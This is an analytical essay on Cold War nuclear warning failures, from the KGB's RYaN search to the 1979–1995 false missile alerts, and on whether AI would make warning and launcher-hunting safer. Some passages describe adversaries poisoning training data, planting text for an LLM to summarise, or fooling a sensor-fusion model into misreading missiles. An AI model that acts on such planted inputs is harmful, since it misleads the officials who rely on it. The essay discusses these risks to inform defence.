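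The search for signs of attack became more urgent in the spring of 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He set up an institute to run the search and gave it until November to send out its first requirements, despite pleas for more time. Some officers in the field thought the haste had produced poor questions. The KGB's offices abroad had to watch the president's airborne headquarters and the federal emergency agency. They also had to track the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because the rich might move their valuables before a war.

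The KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators by 1984–85, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Many concerned buildings in Washington, and one concerned the White House parking lot. The East German security service, the Stasi, kept a forty-page version, which the Wilson Center has published as *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984). It groups the signs under political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. A memorandum by the Stasi's deputy minister records that KGB experts spent five days in August 1984 discussing RYaN with the Stasi (Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). The KGB also obtained money for 300 new posts, according to Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified documents. The blog finds hints in the same Stasi papers that officers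 in both services were uneasy about the programme.

### How demands for reports produced alarming reports

In February 1983, Moscow told its residencies in NATO countries to report on preparations for nuclear attack every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The Board notes that the KGB had never before required residencies to report that they had found nothing. The change could have been useful, because a long run of empty reports is evidence that no attack is coming.

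None of the KGB political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that their office was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. In March 1984 the residency took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England, and cabled it to Moscow as "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for over three years. That same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles.

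The list of indicators also included blood drives, because a government that expects casualties will want to collect blood. The residency found a story about a local campaign for donors and passed it on, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

The Board calls this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. The KGB routinely sent field reports without naming their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper cutting from a well-placed agent's account. The officers who wrote the reports were sceptical, but the reports did not convey their doubts.

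### Able Archer 83 and the argument over how close war came

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures and simulated moving forces through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had started and finished at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet war plans had long assumed that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise.

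On 8 or 9 November, Moscow ordered its residencies in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases, and the London residency took the order as a sign of the concern behind RYaN. Soviet units flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Some units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. The alert seems to have ended by 11 November. American commanders did not raise their own readiness in response. The Board thinks this was right, but adds that they acted on instinct and without guidance. American intelligence did not learn of some of the Soviet actions until weeks later.

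The Board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", but said it was hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Board offered its account as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence and asked others to re-examine it.

Some historians think later writers have been much less careful. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes critics who call the study of the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". These critics complain that authors cite one another and rely on the same few sources. The Archive itself thinks the Soviet leaders were both afraid and putting on a show. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, points to numerous Stasi reports and thinks the accepted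 view that the RYaN programme played a central role in November 1983 is probably wrong.

The dates partly support his doubts. The newspaper cable and the blood donors belong to early 1984, and the surviving catalogue is later still. They show how RYaN distorted intelligence, but not that it brought the world close to war in November 1983. The evidence for that claim is Soviet military movements, the telegram to the residencies and people's later accounts. The Soviet archives that could settle the question remain closed.

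### How AI could repeat these errors

A shortage of real cases limits LLMs in this field, and for this task there are none. No state has ever prepared and carried out a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state, so nobody can train a model on labelled examples. Developers can use substitutes, as the KGB did when it drew on the Second World War.

The alternative is to train software on normal activity and have it mark whatever is unusual, which requires no examples of an attack. But a program that compared Able Archer 83 with earlier versions of the exercise would have correctly marked it as unusual and could not have determined that it was harmless. Long lists of indicators add to the false alarms. If software monitored all 292 of the KGB's indicators and marked only the most extreme 1 per cent of days for each, it would still mark about three indicators on an average day with no attack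 in preparation. Real preparation is so rare that nearly all the alarms would be false.

An adversary who knows or guesses which indicators a model uses can also feed it misleading data. The Board found a case where the United States may have done this to the KGB unintentionally. The FBI noted that American agencies running double agents had sometimes handed over material that could be read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack. With AI, an adversary can try to deceive the software as well as the analyst, for instance by parking decoys in places that a vision model associates with launchers, or by planting text that an LLM will later summarise. Shaw and colleagues warn that LLMs create new opportunities for such data poisoning.

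Deception can be defensive. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, suggests that a state could use strategic deception to protect its retaliatory forces from AI-assisted reconnaissance. A state that fears an attack on its missiles might therefore hide them or move them in misleading ways, and the other side's software could classify this behaviour as preparation for an attack.

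The Greenham Common cable is an example of a claim that lost its source as it moved up the reporting chain. An LLM can drop a source from a summary as easily as it drops a "probable", and any summary based on that one will omit it too. Software could prevent this by attaching a record of origin to every claim and keeping it through each round of editing. This is mostly a matter of design, but the record is lost when somebody copies a sentence into a slide.

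Once a report's origin is lost, analysts may count the same report several times. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose analysts put the odds that an adversary is preparing to attack at 1 to 100, and a certain kind of report is four times as likely to appear if the adversary is preparing to attack as if it is not. One report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 100, which is a probability of about 4 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), which raises the probability to about 39 per cent. If all three repeat a single newspaper story, the probability is still about 4 per cent, and an analyst or program that treats them as independent will overestimate it about tenfold.

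RYaN was vulnerable to this mistake. The KGB, Soviet military intelligence and their allied services were all looking for the same kinds of sign, partly in open sources. Headquarters also sent reports from elsewhere to London to encourage more effort there. Saltini and colleagues report that General Cotton has spoken of AI drawing on allied contributions through shared datasets. Such sharing could make copies easier to spot if the datasets record where each item began, but otherwise it will only spread more copies.

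AI would also remove some friction that worked in RYaN's favour. The London officers grumbled, argued with their chief and often failed to send the fortnightly report, so Moscow had to keep reminding them. An AI agent with the same instructions would send the report on time, and if told to find signs of preparation for war, it would probably find some every fortnight.

### The case for faster comparison

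Defenders of AI can fairly reply that RYaN failed at tasks that machines do well. Its officers sent fragments to Moscow without context, and nobody seems to have asked how many British towns held blood drives in an ordinary month. Software could have answered that in seconds, and it could have matched the Greenham Common cable to the newspaper story behind it. It could also have checked for missing signs of an attack, since a real attack would require many preparations at once and an exercise leaves most of them out. A system that reported the absent signs as prominently as the present ones might have shown Soviet leaders that Able Archer was a drill.

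The same tools could have helped Washington. American officials told the Board that they had been unable to match secret movements by their own forces with Soviet activity that might have been a response. A program that compared the two records might have shown that Soviet units were reacting to NATO, and someone could then have changed the exercise or explained it.

Chinese analysts have made this argument too, according to Saalman. The Tsinghua report that discusses deception also argues that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. But it warns that the same reconnaissance could find mobile missile launchers and weaken a state's ability to retaliate. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.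 In the United States, experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues counted greater confidence in nuclear warning among the main opportunities of the new technology.

RYaN offers some support for this. Its urgency had begun to fade by mid-1984, and by early 1985 the KGB was no longer taking the threat of surprise attack seriously. The Board thinks one reason was that the expected attack had not come, and presumes that the enormous search had not produced the concrete signs Soviet leaders were looking for. The lack of evidence did eventually reassure them, but it took more than two years, which faster comparison might have shortened.

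How much AI would have helped depends on the leaders using it. Headquarters rewarded alarming reports and had a theory of American behaviour that no report could easily refute. Software built for the same managers would probably have used the same indicators and weighted them the same way. AI can reassure leaders only if somebody asks it for innocent explanations and treats them as a valuable result. The Board's advice to American analysts would help here. It wanted them to estimate how likely each plausible explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. In 1984 an analyst using this method could have thought propaganda the most likely explanation and still have advised caution over exercises, because wrongly dismissing Soviet fear would have been so dangerous.

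Evidence on how well current systems perform covers only parts of the job. The precision reported for China's Jilin-1 satellite implies that about one in twenty of its identifications is wrong, but precision does not measure how many objects it misses or what the objects are for. Rhombus's success rate is for predictions, but it means little without a list of them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss, but Agahi describes only a plan to develop the technology, not a test of it.

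A fair test would give a system archived data from past exercises and crises without revealing how they ended, then compare its answers with those of analysts and of a rule that always predicts no attack. This would measure how often the system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss real preparations for nuclear war, because the archive contains none between nuclear-armed states. For the same reason, the rule that always predicts no attack would get a perfect score.

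## Would AI make missile warning more reliable?

Tactical warning seems better suited to machines than strategic warning. It concerns whether missiles are in the air, and sensors can measure their heat, speed and course, whereas strategic warning requires analysts to guess at a government's intentions. Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that the rule-based software warning centres have used since the Cold War handles inputs its engineers foresaw well and others badly. A model trained on data might cope better with messy signals, but it would have to learn what a nuclear missile attack looks like without any real examples.

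### From a missile's heat to the President

The engines of a long-range missile burn for only the first few minutes of its flight, and infrared satellites can detect their heat. After the engines stop, the missile coasts, and a ground radar picks it up once it has climbed above the radar's horizon. The American radars that cover the polar routes are in Alaska, Greenland and England. They can calculate where the missile will land after tracking it for a short time.

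According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the first generation of infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, and the polar radars gave about 15. For the 10 to 15 minutes in between, the officers on duty might have to rely on the satellites alone.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites report a launch | 25–30 minutes before impact |
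| First conferences | Duty officers at several command posts compare displays and question the sensor sites | Just under 6 minutes in November 1979 |
| Confirmation | Radars pick up the missiles, or fail to | About 15 minutes before impact |
| Attack conference | Commanders brief the President, who decides | 3–7 minutes, as the White House understood it in 1979 |
| Execution | Crews authenticate the order and launch | Whatever remains |

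These figures date from the Cold War, and one comes from a single incident, so they indicate rough proportions rather than exact timings. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American NC3, puts current warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines.

Under President Carter, duty officers began with a Missile Display Conference and moved to a Threat Assessment Conference if the danger looked serious. Only a Missile Attack Conference brought in the President and the secretary of defense. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could order bomber crews to start their engines on an unconfirmed warning, without waiting for these conferences, because aircraft on the ground are easy to destroy. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to Carter, Secretary of Defense Brown (1980) called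 this necessary because SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. The practice also meant that a false alarm could set off activity at air bases before anyone had judged whether it was real.

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree, protects against mistakes that only one kind tends to make. Sunlight on a cloud could look like a missile's exhaust to two infrared satellites, but the cloud would not look like a missile to a radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have produced the same false alarm, because the moon has no exhaust plume.

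The number of false warnings depends on what one counts. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1978), told him in March 1978 that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. The commander in charge of warning had expressed no confidence in any of them. That must be a narrow count, because duty officers also held conferences about real Soviet test launches. Brown reported some 50 to 60 of these launches a year. Most were heading in a harmless direction, and the officers quickly dismissed them.

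### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran missile warning, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, the attack came from software for testing NORAD's computers and had somehow passed into the regular warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Lieutenant General Hartinger of NORAD later wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure.

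The computers automatically sent the false attack data to SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Brown explained what happened next in an earlier memorandum, which Odom, a White House military assistant, arranged for Carter to see (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. NORAD's faulty display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the officers also received some data directly from the sensors. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. The Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

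Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system built to integrate all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only someone who could look outside the sensor data would realise that it was false.

Brown's account complicates Lin's argument. The real sensors detected nothing throughout, which showed the officers that the attack was false. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the same evidence. If it had taken its data from NORAD's computer, downstream of the fault, the data would have shown a complete and consistent attack, and Lin would be right. So the answer depends more on where the model gets its data than on how capable it is. But training gives a further reason to take Lin seriously.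 With no real attacks to learn from, engineers would have to train a model on simulations. The 1979 test scenario was itself a simulation, so it would have very closely matched what the model had learned to classify as an attack.

The officers also had some luck. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made people sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the outcome could have been worse in a tense period, or if the Soviets had tested a missile at the same moment. With 55 tests a year, the chance of one in any given hour is roughly 1 in 160.

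### June 1980: a faulty chip

On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two incoming missiles, and then 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 and then 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post, although NORAD's own screens had shown no missiles.

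The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traces the error to a minicomputer that turned NORAD's data into messages for the other command posts. It should have sent a row of zeros when there were no missiles to report, but it had started replacing some with twos. The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the indications that came from the sensors themselves were blank on the command posts' display boards. Even so, closing the Threat Assessment Conference took 32 minutes, about as long as a missile takes to arrive.

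Engineers then added an automatic check to detect the fault if it recurred. It did on 6 June, but the check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD gave up on the repair and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

A fusion model would have been of little use here. It would have correctly reported no missiles, and the minicomputer could then have turned that report into 200 missiles. A monitor that compared the displays at all the command posts might have helped, since only some of them showed an attack. But that comparison needs only a few lines of ordinary code, with no machine learning. The failure on 6 June is also a warning that automatic fault detectors can have faults of their own.

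Officials drew different lessons from these alarms. Brown was considerably reassured by the 1979 alarm because people had overridden the computer, but by June 1980 he told Carter that he had even less confidence in the computers. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. In later testimony, GAO put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million. A scientist in another congressional office told UPI (2019) that the military's computer network had been "going to war" in 1979.

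Historians disagree about which false alarm prompted the best-known telephone call of the period, in which Odom woke Brzezinski to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive, following the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The false display of 2,020 missiles that day makes his date rather plausible. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

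### September 1983 and January 1995: sunlight and a research rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensors. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the radars showed nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds at an unusual angle.

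Sensor fusion would have had almost no other data to combine with the infrared signal at first, because missiles from the American Midwest would have needed many minutes to come into view of a Soviet radar. An empty radar screen therefore proved little early in the alarm. A model with only the infrared data might have recognised the reflection if it had been trained on similar ones. Otherwise, five bright points over a missile base would have looked like five launches. Petrov's best argument came from outside the sensor data, as in Lin's account of 1979, but it could have been wrong. An attacker could have opened with a few missiles to destroy Moscow's command posts, and another officer might have reasoned that way.

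On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To the radar operators, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the rocket's course showed that it was no threat to Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Moscow took the alert.

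Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A fusion model would have correctly confirmed that a large rocket was climbing from the direction of Norway. Software that searched government correspondence for launch notices and showed them to the radar operators could have resolved the matter. This mundane use of AI is perhaps the most helpful one in any of the four cases, although an up-to-date list of launches on the operators' desks would have worked just as well.

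### Why the second sensor is worth so much

In three of the alarms, an independent source contradicted the false information or failed to support it. A hypothetical example shows how much that independence helps. Suppose an attack is under way during one in every 100,000 checks the system makes. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks when there is no attack.

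Over 100 million occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would report 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is therefore 990 in about 101,000, or roughly 1 per cent.

A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would detect 980 of the 990 attacks but repeat only one in a thousand of the false alarms, leaving 100. When both sensors raise an alarm, there is therefore a real attack in 980 of 1,080 cases, or about 91 per cent. If instead one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, 10,000 false alarms remain, and the chance that a double alarm means an attack falls to about 9 per cent.

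| What has sounded | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Both, sharing 1 in 100 false alarms | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Both, sharing 1 in 10 | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Both, sharing all of them | 980 | 100,000 | 1% |

The officer on duty cannot tell the last four rows apart, because in each one two sensors report an attack. If the sensors share just 1 per cent of their false alarms, the probability that the attack is real falls from near-certainty to about 50 per cent.

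The starting odds matter as much. In a crisis, intelligence might persuade officers that the chance of attack is already 1 in 1,000. A single alarm would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack, and alarms from two sensors that share one false alarm in ten would mean 91 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Those conclusions are right if the intelligence is sound. If it comes from something like the Soviet RYaN programme, its mistake will distort how the officers read the sensors.

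### What happens when one model reads both sensors

AI sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening, interpreting each reading in light of the others. This helps because a faint radar return that would be meaningless alone may be significant if a satellite detected heat near the same place a few minutes earlier. Saltini and colleagues expect this kind of fusion to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster.

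The same advantage can weaken the two-sensor rule. If a model mistakes an infrared reflection for a launch, that error can affect how it interprets the radar data, and it may classify clutter as the missile. The radar is then no longer an independent check. This puts the system below the second row of the table, but nobody knows how far below. A commander who sees only the combined score cannot tell whether the two sensors clearly agreed or the model's reading of one affected its reading of the other.

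In principle, a good fusion model could learn how often the sensors fail together and discount their agreement accordingly. Given the figure of one in ten, it would correctly report a 9 per cent chance of attack. But that figure is hard to estimate, because a decent warning system produces very few double false alarms to learn from. In the example, two unrelated sensors would both be wrong on about one quiet occasion in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system was no worse, testers would need about three million quiet occasions without a double false alarm. Those occasions would also have to include many unusual ones, because the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 suggest that unusual conditions cause the errors.

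Designers can keep much of the protection by giving each sensor its own model, with different training data and preferably different engineers, and by showing officers each verdict before the combined one. They could also keep the direct lines from sensors to command posts, which revealed that the 1979 attack warning was false. Saltini gives similar general advice, that AI is most useful in narrow tasks with a redundant system alongside it. This arrangement loses some sensitivity to faint signals, but that seems acceptable for a country whose submarines would survive a first strike.

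### Where a warning model could go wrong

The most fundamental problem is the reliance on simulated training data. Engineers can add data from real missile tests and space launches, but these usually involve one rocket or a few, on routes that the operators know. A simulated mass attack reflects only its designers' assumptions about a real one. A model trained on such simulations will perform well on others by the same designers, but those results reveal little about how it would handle a real attack or a new kind of false alarm.

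A model may fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar. Saltini notes that deep-learning systems can give wrong answers with great confidence, as when vision models detect objects that are not there. In missile warning, a model could classify a harmless signal as a missile or miss a real one. Testers can check a model's confidence scores against common events such as test launches, but they have no cases of a nuclear missile attack to check, so they cannot know how often a score of 0.97 for an attack would be correct.

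An adversary might also try to deceive the system. To fool a satellite and a radar separately, an attacker needs a heat source for the satellite to detect and a solid object for the radar, in the right places at the right times. If one model interprets the data from both, an attacker who has got into the network or corrupted the training data may need to deceive only the model. Hays lists decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms caused by cyberattack among the things that fusion software must distinguish from real launches. An attacker preparing a real strike would presumably want the model to make the opposite error and classify real missiles as clutter.

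### The case for AI

The case for AI is strongest for false alarms in which a sensor detects a real object but misidentifies it. On 3 October 1979, a month before the test-software incident, a radar in Oregon mistook an incoming space object for a submarine-launched missile. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference and woke Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he told Brzezinski he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Objects fall from orbit often enough to provide plenty of real training examples, and a submarine attack leaves hardly any time to check a second sensor. A good classifier might have identified the object before officers called anyone.

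According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program in 2024 for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in sensor readings that could indicate broken equipment. Fewer false alarms would also reduce a risk that Brown worried about in 1980, that people might ignore a real warning after repeated false ones.

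AI could also resolve conflicting signals sooner. Lin accepts this possibility but adds that AI could produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. Hays thinks clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more people. AI can shorten the time spent comparing data and telephoning, which was almost six minutes in November 1979, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier. Saving five of those minutes would roughly double the three to seven minutes that Brzezinski thought a President would have.

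Leaders might not spend those minutes deliberating, and they could also gain them without AI. Lin points out that a country with no missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning to save them, and could wait for an ambiguous alarm to clear up.

### What the Pentagon is trying to buy

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to build the data-combining system that Agahi describes as planned. The unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would merge radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of missile and space threats. Its output would go to human operators and directly to other machines. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The specification covers space and missile threats in general and does not assign the software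 to nuclear warning, but the two would use much of the same data.

Some of the requirements would help with the problems above, because the software must give a confidence score, show its reasoning and record where its data came from. The request is much vaguer about accuracy than about speed. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that bidders should demonstrate "significant" improvements over existing systems in detecting and identifying events. Military Times also describes two partnerships to put AI into missile defence, between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI. Neither these accounts nor Agahi's description of Northrop's earlier software includes a false-alarm rate or a test result. Bidders had until 24 September to reply to the Defense Innovation Unit, so its product is still at the proposal stage.

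The risk of counting the same evidence twice is a reason for some caution about the plan to mix intelligence reports with sensor data. If a report that an adversary is dispersing its missiles has already raised the model's score, an officer who considers both the score and the report will count the report twice. The officer could avoid this by asking for a score based only on the sensors, if the software can produce one.

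Certification would be a further hurdle for any system that joins the nuclear warning network itself. The current American infrared satellites have nuclear certification, a formal process to establish that a system will perform exactly as intended even under attack. Hays reports that the armed forces are adding large numbers of cheaper satellites faster than officials can work out how to certify such a network. Officials also have not settled how much weight to give data from uncertified satellites, or how to guarantee the safety of a system in which AI combines the data.

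## Could AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

Mobile launchers and missile submarines secure a state's ability to retaliate only while an attacker does not know where to aim, because a nearby nuclear explosion would wreck either one. AI could make them easier to find, since it is good at finding faint patterns in more data than people could look through.

The threat would vary by country. China and Russia have mobile launchers, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out, while the United States, Britain and France do not. China and Russia would therefore worry about better ways of finding these launchers. Advances in finding submarines would worry every country that sends missiles to sea, and Britain most of all, because submarines carry its entire nuclear force.

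Shanahan calls the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising, and Lin's first example of how AI could raise nuclear risk is submarine-hunting. Both argue that if an adversary could reliably find a state's missile launchers or submarines, that state would have less reason to trust its ability to retaliate, and the adversary would have more reason to try a disarming first strike. Neither claims that anyone can reliably find them yet.

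The condition is hard to meet, because an attacker who finds most of the weapons may still face devastating retaliation. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, enough to destroy five cities, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, that chance would be only about a third. AI Frontiers adds that the attacker would have to destroy the submarines and prevent a launch on warning at the same time.

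### Looking for trucks from orbit

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired some 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Allied forces tried intensely to destroy the launch trucks but had minimal success, according to the Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch: Countering Theater Ballistic Missiles* (2017). Sensors have improved enormously since then, but tracking a mobile launcher still involves the same tasks. A sensor has to cover the right place and return before the launcher has gone far. An analyst or software then has to recognise the launcher among other vehicles and match each sighting to the next. AI can do much of the recognising and matching. It can also schedule satellites better, but it cannot provide satellite images of a forest when no satellite is passing over it.

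Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that coincide over land in about 30 per cent of all hours (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not be a significant threat to a nuclear deterrent.

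The satellites also have to pass over the same place often. Planet, a commercial company, has 21 satellites that can make out objects about half a metre across. Together they pass over a given place six times a day on average, or once every four hours if the passes are evenly spaced. Planet intends to raise this to as many as 30 passes a day, or one every 48 minutes. It also photographs the whole Earth daily with smaller satellites, but at a resolution of four metres, so a large truck fills only a few pixels.

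Radar works at night and through cloud, so any serious attempt to track mobile launchers would depend on it. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna and produce a sharp picture of the ground. Moving-target radar detects the slight frequency shift in echoes from moving objects. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected cars travelling as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. A launcher that stops disappears from moving-target radar, so an attacker would have to switch between the two methods without losing the vehicle.

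Tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites used to be too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of satellites meant for this purpose. The most capable option, with 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion.

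Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. Each one can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could, and a hundred of them would cost $0.5–1 billion, not far below the old price of a single large satellite. But a hundred satellites in different places would leave shorter gaps between observations than one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. That would be a large programme, but SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communications satellites in orbit by April 2024.

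Drones can get much closer and stay longer, but they cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime, and in war they have to survive its air defences. Signals can also reveal a force's position. Several satellites together can locate a radio transmitter, and crews carry phones. Shaw and colleagues cite a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers, whose phones had given away their position, according to the Russian government. They call the data that people and machines leave behind "digital exhaust", and they argue that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it used to because AI can search so much of it. A missile crew could leave its phones in the garrison, but it would find it harder to keep all its suppliers, relatives and passing motorists off the network.

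### What an hour's head start is worth

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher, which then drives off at speed *v*. After a time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, with an area of π(*vt*)². A warhead that destroys launchers out to a distance *R* covers an area of π*R*². Dividing the first area by the second gives a standard estimate of how many warheads an attacker needs for one launcher:

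number of warheads = (*vt*/*R*)²

If a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead has a lethal radius of 5 kilometres, a one-hour gap requires (40/5)² = 64 warheads. A 15-minute gap requires (10/5)² = 4, a sixteenth as many, because the number rises with the square of the time.

This is an upper bound, because launchers keep to roads and so cannot reach most of the circle. (Destroying a launcher that could drive anywhere would take somewhat more warheads than the formula gives, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap.) On a single road, the launcher must be on a stretch 2*vt* long, and each warhead covers 2*R* of it, so the attacker needs only *vt*/*R* warheads.

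| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher can cover | Warheads, if it can go anywhere | Warheads, on a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 4 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 16 | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 30 km | 36 | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 64 | 8 |
| 90 minutes | 60 km | 144 | 12 |

These numbers agree fairly well with Fetter and Sankaran's estimates for such a barrage. They give several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for each launcher that can use many roads or drive off them. For 100 launchers that have an hour's head start and can go in any direction, the formula gives 6,400 warheads, more than any state deploys.

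A launcher can keep moving after a satellite photographs it, while the image reaches the ground, software or analysts recognise the launcher, a leader decides, and the missile flies. The flight alone takes 20 to 40 minutes for a long-range ballistic missile. AI can shorten the recognition step to seconds. But even if a satellite were looking at the launcher when the attacker fired, a 30-minute flight would still put the attacker in the second row of the table. Sending the missile a new position during its flight would help, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive one because it fears that an adversary could interfere with the signal.

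A weapon already near its target has a much shorter flight. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi suggests that conventional weapons loitering in the region could hit a mobile launcher faster than any American nuclear force could. Ukraine did something similar in June 2025, when it launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. But the bombers were standing on known airfields, so the attack is little evidence that drones could find a launcher that has driven into a forest.

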